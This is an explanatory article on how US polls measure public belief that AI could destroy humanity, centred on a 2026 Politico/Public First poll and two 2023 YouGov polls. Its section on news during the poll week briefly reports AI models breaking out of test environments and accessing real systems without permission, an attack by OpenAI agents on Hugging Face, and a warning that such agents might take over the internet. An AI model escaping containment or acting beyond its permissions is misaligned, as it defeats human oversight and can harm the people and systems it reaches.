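# The 2026 Politico/Public First poll on AI destroying humanity, compared with earlier US polls

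## What extinction-risk polls ask and how their percentages are made

Extinction-risk polls ask members of the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out or destroy humanity. American pollsters have conducted them regularly since 2023, and the published percentages range from under 10% to over 70%. In September 2026, the news outlet Politico and the polling firm Public First reported that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Pollsters can honestly report such different figures because each figure depends on the question, the answer options, who responded, and how the pollster reduced their answers to one number.

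### Why the polling began in 2023

A few pollsters had raised the subject earlier. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research project AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. It also includes a 2018 survey by the research center GovAI in which 12% expected highly capable machine intelligence to have an extremely bad outcome, an answer that covered human extinction.

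Regular polling began after the public had encountered the technology and heard experts warn about it. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it soon set records for the growth of a technology product (HISTORY.com editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated March 22, 2023, and signed by thousands, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Twelve days later, the polling firm YouGov (2023) quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" in a question to 20,810 US adults, and asked the same people about human extinction. On May 30, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk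 of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) already cited a poll as a sign of growing public unease. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023) counted some 28 high-quality public surveys on AI in the first eight months of that year.

### Likelihood, concern and agreement

Pollsters ask about extinction risk in three main ways. One is a likelihood question, about how likely an outcome is or how large the risk is. In March 2023, Public First asked about the risk that an advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%, according to AI Impacts. Many likelihood questions specify a time horizon, the period the question covers. A respondent can reasonably think extinction is impossible within ten years but quite possible within a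 hundred, so two polls with different horizons may get very different numbers from people who hold the same view.

A concern question asks how worried the respondent is. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were, if at all, about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The answer depends on both how likely people think that outcome is and how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still be very concerned, because the loss would be total. The percentage who say they are concerned is therefore a poor guide to how many people expect it to happen.

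In an agree-disagree question, the pollster gives respondents a statement and asks whether they agree with it. AI Impacts lists three organizations that used the Center for AI Safety's sentence this way within about seven weeks. The research group Rethink Priorities found 59% in agreement in early June 2023, and YouGov found 55% two days later. In July the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution, found 70%. Results for the same sentence therefore differed by as much as 15 points. The institute interviewed voters, while the other two interviewed adults in general. The share who took neither side also differed, from 15% in the Rethink Priorities survey to 27% in YouGov's. Agreeing with the sentence is not the same as forecasting extinction, since a person may want governments to guard against a danger that they think is remote.

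Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence, which may have raised the 61% who told Reuters/Ipsos in May 2023 that AI threatens humanity's future. Small changes in wording can affect answers to every kind of question. In a 2005 example from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 51% of respondents favored letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but only 44% favored letting doctors assist such patients "in committing suicide". Earlier questions in a survey can also shift the answers to later ones, which is called an order effect. This is one reason to look closely at two differently built YouGov polls from April 2023 that asked the same extinction question.

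### From answers to a headline

The response scale is the set of answers a respondent can choose from. Suppose a pollster asks how large the risk is that AI will wipe out humanity, and gets the following answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Large risk | 12% | 12% |
| Moderate risk | 21% | 33% |
| Small risk | 29% | 62% |
| No risk | 22% | 84% |
| Don't know | 16% | 100% |

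News reports rarely print all five rows. They add several answers into one percentage, which requires choosing a cut point, the place on the scale from which answers count. With the cut point at "moderate", an editor can report that a third of Americans see a serious risk of extinction from AI (33%). With it at "small", the headline becomes that six in ten see a risk (62%). Adding "small" to "no risk" instead gives the headline that half of Americans see little or no risk (51%). All three headlines are accurate, and the 29% who chose "small risk" are counted in both the 62% and the 51%.

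The share of people counted as concerned depends on which answers are added together. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked voters how concerned they were about a threat to the existence of the human race. AI Impacts records 24% as extremely concerned, 19% as very concerned, 33% as somewhat concerned and 18% as not at all concerned. The total is 43% without the "somewhat concerned" answers and 76% with them. The scale was also unbalanced, with three answers expressing concern and one expressing none. YouGov's April question had two of each, and 46% chose one of the two concerned answers.

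A numerical scale that lists several very small numbers may also lead respondents to give lower estimates. Public First offered six answers for the risk of extinction within a hundred years, and the median, 1%, was the third-lowest. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction by 2100, a somewhat shorter period, and the median was 15%. The two surveys differed in more than their answer lists, so the gap can't be attributed to the lists alone, but it is a reason not to treat either median as what Americans "really" believe.

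Pollsters also have to decide how to count "don't know" answers. If the pollster in the invented example drops the 16% who did not know and recalculates, the 62% who see at least a small risk become 74% (62 divided by 84), and the 33% become 39%. Telephone interviewers often leave "don't know" off the list they read out and record it only when a respondent volunteers it. Online surveys either show it as an option or leave it out. When Pew Research Center moved its own surveys from telephone to web, it found that questions with many volunteered answers of this kind tended to show larger shifts than others.

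Headlines can omit middle answers in the same way. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites a British government survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were about equal. Reporting only the first two figures would show twice as many pessimists as optimists but leave out the largest group.

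### Who answers

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, so nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. *Survey Methodology* (2026), from AP-NORC, a joint polling center of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, describes a panel recruited this way. NORC picks households at random from a list that covers about 97% of US households and invites them by mail, email, telephone and personal visits to join a standing panel. For each survey, it then draws panel members at random. People still decide for themselves whether to take part. In July 2026, 1,165 adults completed a survey. About 25% of the sampled households had joined the panel, and about 30% of the panel members NORC invited to the survey finished it, which multiplies out to a response rate of 7.4%.

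Companies recruit volunteers for opt-in panels through social media advertisements, websites that reward people for taking surveys, or self-enrollment, and then select respondents from that pool. This is much cheaper than a probability survey, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) attributes the spread of opt-in panels to the rising cost of probability surveys. Research on AI attitudes relies heavily on volunteers. Of the 112 studies from 2014 to 2023 for which Dreksler and colleagues knew the sampling method, 18% used probability samples.

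Both kinds of pollster then weight the results, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less so that the sample resembles the population. If college graduates make up half of a sample but 35% of adults, each graduate gets a weight of 0.7 (35 divided by 50) and everyone else a weight of 1.3 (65 divided by 50). To match several characteristics, pollsters commonly use a method called raking, in which they adjust the weights to fit one characteristic at a time and repeat the process until all of them fit. Public First (2023) used raking to weight its March 2023 sample of 2,052 US adults by race, education, state, and the combination of age and gender. Weighting can correct only for characteristics the pollster measures, so if people who sign up for online surveys think about AI more than others of the same age and education, that difference remains in the weighted results.

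Researchers disagree about how much the choice of sample matters. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based samples from 2021 against 28 figures known from government data. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability-based ones. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who click "yes" regardless of the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated items, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability-based samples. Such answers distort results most when the true figure is small. If 5% of honest respondents would say yes to a question, and 8% of the sample say yes to everything, the poll will show about 13%.

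The problem may have grown since. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to AAPOR's annual conference, Langer (2026) cites a study of several panels that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 20% of cases, and in 41% on one panel. But Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection is no longer a reliable mark of an accurate survey. Pew's own study gives them a little support, since the probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points while the opt-in samples came within 3. Errors of this size matter for any single poll, but typical errors are far too small to produce a range from under 10% to over 70%.

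### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little, because a different draw would have picked different people. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for this, usually at 95% confidence. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains the phrase: if a pollster could run the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true value. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the formula is

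margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who gave the answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95% confidence. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 1,000 respondents, 0.25 divided by 1,000 has a square root of 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way. With 2,000 respondents the same steps give 2.2 points. Doubling the sample thus removes less than a third of the margin, and halving it takes four times as many people.

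Weighting widens the margin because the result then rests more heavily on some respondents than on others, and chance quirks in the heavily weighted ones count for more. AAPOR (2016) gives a common correction, which is to multiply the margin by

√( 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / mean of the weights)² )

In the example with graduates, half the weights are 0.7 and half are 1.3, so the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the multiplier is 1.04. The margin for 1,000 people grows only from 3.1 to 3.2 points. It grows more in surveys that weight on many characteristics. For AP-NORC's 1,165 respondents, the plain formula gives 2.9 points, but the center reports 3.7. A simple random sample of about 700 people would have the same margin.

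The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel does not provide. The June 2026 version of AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) lets pollsters report a measure of precision for such a sample only if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. For any sample, the margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, not bias from a loaded question or a lopsided response scale.

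### Why repeated questions matter

To find out whether concern has risen, the same pollster has to ask the same question in the same words at different dates. If one firm finds 30% in 2023 and another finds 50% in 2026 with a different wording, the 20-point difference could come from a change in opinion, a different response scale, or both, and you can't tell which from the two numbers alone. Pew Research Center advises pollsters who track opinion to keep the surrounding questions similar too, because earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. Comparing two polls also increases the margin of error. Two simple random samples of 1,000 each have a margin of 3.1 points near 50%, but the margin on the difference between them is about 4.4 points, so a move from 48% to 51% could easily be due to chance. A steady change over many polls is better evidence that opinion has shifted than a single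 jump.

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys cover a single moment. The two recurring YouGov surveys it charts ask about automation of people's own jobs and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but neither asks about extinction.

Polls with identical wording may still not be comparable if their respondents differ. In 2026, YouGov apologized for surveys it had conducted for the Bible Society, which had suggested a rise in churchgoing among Generation Z. According to Langer, YouGov had failed to switch on some of its fraud controls in 2024, and fraudulent respondents had moved the key result by a few points.

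## Politico/Public First, September 2026: 63% see at least a moderate risk

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15, 2026, and Politico published the results the next day. 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The fullest press account is *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report by the news agency Anadolu in The Express Tribune. Other outlets add a few figures, but none of these accounts gives the full wording of the question or the complete list of answers. Public First asked how likely this outcome was, apparently without a time horizon, since Anadolu uses the word "eventually" in its summary.

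### The sample and its margin of error

The stated margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points. This matches the formula for a simple random sample (1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,064) = 0.0216), so it does not seem to account for weighting.

Other polls suggest how much the simple formula leaves out. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) also polled 2,064 US adults and stated a margin of 2.7 points. That is 1.25 times the simple formula's result, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300 people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, includes a design effect of 1.68. A design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of a survey increase the variance of its results. The margin is multiplied by the square root of this factor, or about 1.3, which raises Annenberg's from 2.7 points to about 3.5. The same design effect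 would raise Public First's from 2.2 to 2.8.

How Public First recruited its respondents matters more, but the press accounts omit it. The firm completed 2,064 online interviews in three days, so it most likely used an opt-in panel, and the true error could be well above 2.2 points. Even so, a majority probably does see at least a moderate risk. The opt-in samples that Pew Research Center tested were off by 5.8 points on average, and subtracting that from 63% leaves 57%.

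### Where the counting starts

The outcome was "almost certain" to 17% of respondents, while 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The remaining 15% or so probably said they did not know, although no press account mentions them.

| Answer | Share | Running total | Running total without the last row |
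|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% | 44% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% | 74% |
| Very small or no risk | 22% | 85% | 100% |
| No reported answer | about 15% | 100% | |

The 63% figure counts everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk. Some 37% thought the risk significant or greater, including the 17%, or about one American in six, who chose "almost certain". More people (48%) thought the risk moderate at most, with 26% choosing "moderate" and 22% a lower risk. "Moderate" was the most common answer, and whether the poll shows a worried majority depends on whether the people who chose it count as worried.

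Leaving out the last row (15%) raises the share from 63% to 74% (63 divided by 85). That calculation is fair only if everyone in that row had no opinion. If some of them picked an answer that journalists did not report, such as "small risk", they belong in the total and 74% is too high.

Two sources describe the top answer, chosen by 17%, differently. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes the 17% to be people who think humanity's demise is almost certain, while Landymore describes them as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out. Someone could hold the second belief without the first, just as someone may be sure that a nuclear war could kill most people on Earth and still expect that it will never happen. We would need the exact question to know which belief respondents were reporting. If many of them read the question Landymore's way,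 fewer than 17% expect extinction.

### A scale with more room at the top

Three of the reported answers are "moderate" or higher. The only lower answers mentioned in press accounts are a very small risk and no risk, which Public First may have offered separately or as one answer. The scale is therefore tilted, either slightly or heavily, towards the answers counted in the 63%.

This kind of tilt raises the combined figure when people answer carelessly. Someone who clicks at random on a balanced scale, with two answers on each side of the cut point, has a 50% chance of being counted in that figure. The chance is 60% with three answers above the cut point and two below, and 75% with three above and one below. If one respondent in ten clicked at random, the tilt would add 1 to 2.5 points to the result.

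The set of answers offered also affects people who have thought about the matter. If Public First did not offer a plain "small risk", respondents who believed the danger was small, but not *very* small, had to either overstate it as "moderate" or understate it as "very small". Any who chose "moderate" are counted in the 63%. A "small risk" option would have drawn some people from both groups, and each one who came from "moderate" would have lowered the headline figure. The 37% who chose something stronger than "moderate" would hardly have changed, because few people hesitate between a small risk and a significant one.

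Finally, respondents take hints from the list of answers. For *Response Scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group's list split the shorter times into several answers and ended with "more than 2½ hours", which 16% chose. Another group's list began with "up to 2½ hours" and split the longer times instead, and about 38% reported watching more than that. People seem to assume that the middle of a list describes the typical person, and to place themselves around it. The same may well happen when they are asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity, because hardly anyone has a figure in mind for that, whereas they can at least try to remember how much television they watch. On a five-answer version of Public First's scale, "moderate" would be the exact middle and a natural choice for anyone without a firm view.

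All of these effects would tend to raise the 63%. Nobody can say by how much, because measuring them would require asking a second group the same question with a different list.

### What people mean by "moderate"

People would interpret risk words differently even if the scale were perfectly balanced. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had discussed the text together without noticing that they disagreed.

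People can misunderstand words for probability even when those words are defined in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, assigns a numerical range to each probability phrase it uses, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how members of the public in 24 countries understood sentences containing these phrases, and found that readers typically took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended.

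The rank of "moderate" varies between risk scales, even official ones. It is the second-highest of the five levels the US Storm Prediction Center uses for severe thunderstorm risk (marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high), but the third-highest answer on Public First's scale.

"Risk" is also ambiguous, because people use it for the chance of an event, how bad the event would be, or some mixture of the two. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly call the risk "very small", because 1% is a small number, or "significant", because few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing and extinction would kill everyone. Two people with the same estimate can thus end up on opposite sides of the cut point. The machine learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 typically gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome (Nolan,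 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). It is not obvious which of Public First's answers a person who agreed with them should have chosen.

For the same reason, the 63% can't be converted into an average probability. It is the share of respondents who described the danger as "moderate" or something stronger. The scale also has a wide gap near the top. A respondent who thinks extinction is more likely than not, but far from certain, would have to choose "significant", the same answer as people who may have meant 5%.

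### The week of the interviews

Public First surveyed people just after unusually heavy news coverage of this danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a series of social media posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan dates the announcement to Monday, September 7, while the Associated Press story in ABC13 Houston's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) dates it to Tuesday. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

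Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two senior employees still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of the account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Both companies had also disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission.

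On Saturday, September 12, the day before the interviews began, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and a July attack by a group of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call over the weekend.

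President Trump responded on Monday, September 14, the poll's second day of interviewing, by posting that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and other bad outcomes were "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles during an on-stage interview with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and assured the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). A week earlier, David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election season.

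The news could have pushed the results in either direction. A week of warnings from people who build AI gave respondents fresh reasons to rate the risk highly and made the subject matter more to them compared with other issues. Trump's posts gave his supporters a reason to rate it lower, though people who answered on Sunday could not have seen them. A breakdown by day might have shown some effect, but the press accounts give only the total for all three days, and they don't compare it with any earlier result from the same question. The 63% is close to the 61% who told Reuters/Ipsos in May 2023 that AI threatens humanity's future, but that was a different question, so the two-point difference is not evidence of a trend.

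Public First also asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. If that question came first, respondents had just read about these warnings when they rated the risk, which may have affected the 63% figure. The press accounts don't give the order of the questions.

### Party, a pause and the sincerity of AI leaders

Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The press accounts do not include the size of either group, but if each had about 650 people, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 5 points, or 6 to 7 after allowing for weighting.

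Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain", so the ten-point difference must come from people who chose "significant" or "moderate", the two words most open to interpretation. The difference is also small by the standards of American politics, considering that the president called the danger a hoax while the poll was under way. A clear majority of Trump voters still said the risk was at least moderate. The parties may be moving apart, however. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern has risen among liberals but not among conservatives since 2023.

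When Public First asked what should happen next, 48% of respondents said that AI is already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

| Group | Pause | Continue | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris voters | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| Trump voters | 44% | 40% | 16% |
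| All adults | 48% | 31% | 21% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two. It is higher for all adults than for either group of voters, so people who voted for someone else or did not vote must have been the least likely to take a side. Even among Trump voters, a pause was 4 points more popular than carrying on, but in a group of that size, a lead that small could be due to chance.

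Each answer combined a policy with a reason for it, so no answer quite fitted a person who wanted a pause to protect jobs but was not worried about other risks. As far as the press accounts show, there was also no option to continue more slowly, which Amodei had just proposed. That omission may matter a good deal, because a CBS News poll the same month found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*. The 48% is best read as the share who prefer a pause to full speed when those are the only choices.

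Since 63% saw a moderate or greater risk and only 48% chose a pause, at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. They may value the benefits more, doubt that a pause would work, or worry about falling behind China. At least 11% chose a pause without rating the risk as "significant" or higher, since only 37% rated it that high.

About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought such statements are marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter chose neither explanation. Landymore concludes that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the question was about sincerity, not accuracy. Respondents could think Amodei is honest but mistaken, or suspect a sales pitch and still believe the danger is real. Those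 in the second group would be counted in both the 26% and the 63%.

### "Fear" and "terrified"

Anadolu's headline, that a majority of Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, is close to the poll's result. But its opening lines round 63% up to "about two-thirds", or 67%, a difference larger than the stated margin of error.

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the right number but describes perceived risk as fear. Most readers will take the headline to mean that 63% are afraid, though it is defensible if "fear" means only that something seems possible, as it can in "I fear it could rain." Pollsters measure fear by asking whether people are concerned. Quinnipiac University did so later in September, and 73% said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, the figure in the headline of Quinnipiac's *The Age Of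 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Landymore's headline in the magazine Futurism goes furthest, describing a majority of Americans as "now terrified" of AI. Public First's answers add up to a majority only if they include the 26% who called the risk moderate, and a terrified person would probably choose a stronger word. Even the 17% at the top of the scale reported a belief about the future, not an emotion. Some of them may be frightened, and others may be resigned to the risk or think it too distant to worry about. "Now" also implies that fear has grown, which a single poll cannot show.

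## YouGov, April 2023: one question in two differently built polls

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans the same extinction question twice in just over a week, and rebuilt the rest of the survey in between. On April 3 it asked 20,810 US adults, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will cause ..." (YouGov 2023). In total, 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not at all concerned and 13% were not sure. The simple margin of error for a sample this large is only 0.7 points, so critics focused on the questions that came before this one.

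### The priming complaint

The survey had three questions, and the one on extinction came last. YouGov first asked how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". In the second question, YouGov quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks", said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in some AI development, and asked whether respondents would support a six-month pause.

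This order could have primed respondents, meaning that it gave them an idea that influenced their next answer. Few people in April 2023 had a settled view on whether AI might end the human race. Someone who had never thought about it had just read that experts were afraid, and could easily have become alarmed too. The extinction question might also seem to assume that AI could end humanity. A respondent who found the idea absurd could only say "not at all concerned", the same answer as someone who thought the danger was real but didn't care.

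### Five changes, same result

YouGov addressed some of this criticism in a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from April 7 to 11. Respondents first rated how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned they were about that happening from any cause. The poll then introduced AI as one of nine possible causes. Respondents rated how likely AI was to end humanity before saying how concerned they were, and the 10% who thought it impossible skipped the concern question. YouGov dropped the question about machine intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions.

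Eighteen percent were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. YouGov included people who skipped the question in its percentages, so among the 90% who answered, just over half were concerned.

The matching results are good evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that the first poll's result came mostly from the warning about "profound risks". If the warning had added 15 or 20 points to concern, removing it should have caused a visible drop. The polls could still have missed a small effect, because the margin of error on the difference between them is at least 3 points.

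But the match doesn't rule out order effects, because YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the changes probably pushed the results in opposite directions.

| Change in the second poll | Plausible effect on concern about AI |
|---|---|
| No "profound risks" beforehand | Lower |
| Earlier questions about the end of humanity | Higher |
| Eight other causes alongside AI | Higher or lower |
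| Likelihood first, with "impossible" as an answer | Slightly lower, or none |
| Adult citizens instead of all adults | Very small |

The eight other causes could have raised or lowered concern about AI. AI may seem less threatening next to nuclear weapons, or respondents who have just said "somewhat concerned" about several threats may keep giving that answer. The filter probably had little effect, since most people who think an outcome is impossible would have said they were not concerned about it anyway. Removing the warning might have lowered concern by 6 points while the new opening questions raised it by 6, leaving the total unchanged. To separate these effects, YouGov would have had to split one sample randomly in half and give both halves the same survey with a single difference.

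### Three wordings for a pause

YouGov did run an experiment of this kind on the pause question. It randomly assigned each respondent in the second poll to one of three wordings, so any differences between the groups' answers could come only from the wording or chance.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original, citing the letter and "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
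| Original, plus a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |

In the third version, critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large economic and social benefits. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That is a reasonable conclusion about large effects, but each group had only about 333 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups was roughly 7 points. The poll could have missed a real effect of 4 or 5 points.

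Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about extinction that month using time horizons and a graded scale, and got much lower figures. It also asked about a pause, with a more neutral wording, and found 51% support. That question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of "more than 1,000" and included the opposing view of others. It also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, so the wording may not be the main reason support was lower.

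Support for the original wording was 69% in the first poll, on April 3, but 61% in the second, a larger gap than chance alone would usually produce in samples of these sizes. YouGov points out that the first poll came soon after the letter, though the second began only four days later. Asking the question after people had considered AI ending the human race may also have lowered support for a pause, which would be the opposite of the effect alleged in the priming complaint. Since the two polls differed by 8 points on identical wording, their exact match on extinction is probably partly luck.

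### AI among nine threats

The second poll also shows how AI compared with other ways the human race might end.

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

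AI ranked fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. An act of God ranked higher by likelihood than by concern, with 62% thinking it likely and 42% concerned about it. Some believers presumably expect God to end the world but do not dread it.

In the bottom row, a quarter of Americans say they are concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, so saying "somewhat concerned" about any cause, including AI, can't require much conviction. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes, and 17% about none.

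In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick, from a list of eleven, up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 22%. AI was fifth again, but with only 16%, and alien invasion fell to 2%. The low AI figure doesn't mean that opinion had softened since 2023, because a respondent could think AI quite likely to end humanity and still rank three other dangers above it. A better comparison with the original concern question is the 37% that YouGov (2025) reported in March 2025.

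### Fewer people worried about extinction than about its causes

Before the second poll mentioned any particular cause, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. That is lower than the figure for AI and far lower than the 66% for nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity also worries that humanity will end.

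YouGov explains this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than a broader event that includes it. Respondents asked about extinction in general have to think of ways it could happen, and may not think of many in a few seconds. Naming a cause gives them one. On this account, the concern is real, but the general question didn't bring it to mind.

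Respondents may also have answered a slightly different question. Nuclear weapons are frightening even if they kill a hundred million people rather than everyone, so someone who fears them may say so without considering whether anyone would survive. Similarly, some of the 46% may have been reporting a general unease about AI. Both explanations probably hold for some people. If the first explanation is right, 46% is a reasonable measure of concern about extinction, but if the second is right, it is too high. The gap between 46% for AI and 43% for extinction in general is small enough to be chance, while the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is not.

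### Young respondents and insincere answers

In the second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Most of this gap seems to have little to do with AI, because the two groups were about as far apart on extinction from any cause (62% and 29%). Among the younger group, 30% also thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to die out within a decade, compared with 13% of the older group.

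Concern also rose with use of AI tools, from 37% among people who never used them to 63% among those who used them somewhat or very often. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more worried about everything.

Young people's answers in polls like this one may be unreliable. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. In the opt-in samples from 2021, Pew Research Center found that people who gave their age as 18 to 29 or said they were Hispanic were the most likely to say yes regardless of the question. About 15% of the young respondents did so, compared with 8% of all adults. The average error for young adults was 11.2 points in the opt-in samples and 3.6 in the probability-based ones.

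Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes two further tests. In February 2022, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true share rounds to zero. In January 2024, it asked 5,140 adults from its own randomly recruited panel five questions from a recent opt-in poll, using the same wording and format. In the opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. In Pew's panel, 3% did, the same as in every other age group. Opposition to legal abortion among adults under 30 was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's panel.

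The Economist and YouGov ran the opt-in poll. Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told the magazine Undark (*Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024) that the survey team had relaxed its quality checks for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that it should have excluded about half of that group. YouGov has since tightened its rules. In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, Sides (2024) defends opt-in polling in general and rates YouGov among the better firms that use it, but advises particular caution with findings that depend on a small subgroup such as young people.

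As a rough illustration for April 2023, if 8% of the whole sample had claimed to be concerned about everything, whatever they thought, removing them would lower the 46% to 41% (38 divided by 92). If 15% of the under-30s had done the same, removing them would lower that group's 60% to 53% (45 divided by 85), still far above the oldest group. Insincere answers could explain the entire age gap only if about 43% of the under-30s had answered this way. Nothing suggests that YouGov's checks failed that badly in April, although the December poll shows that such a failure was possible.

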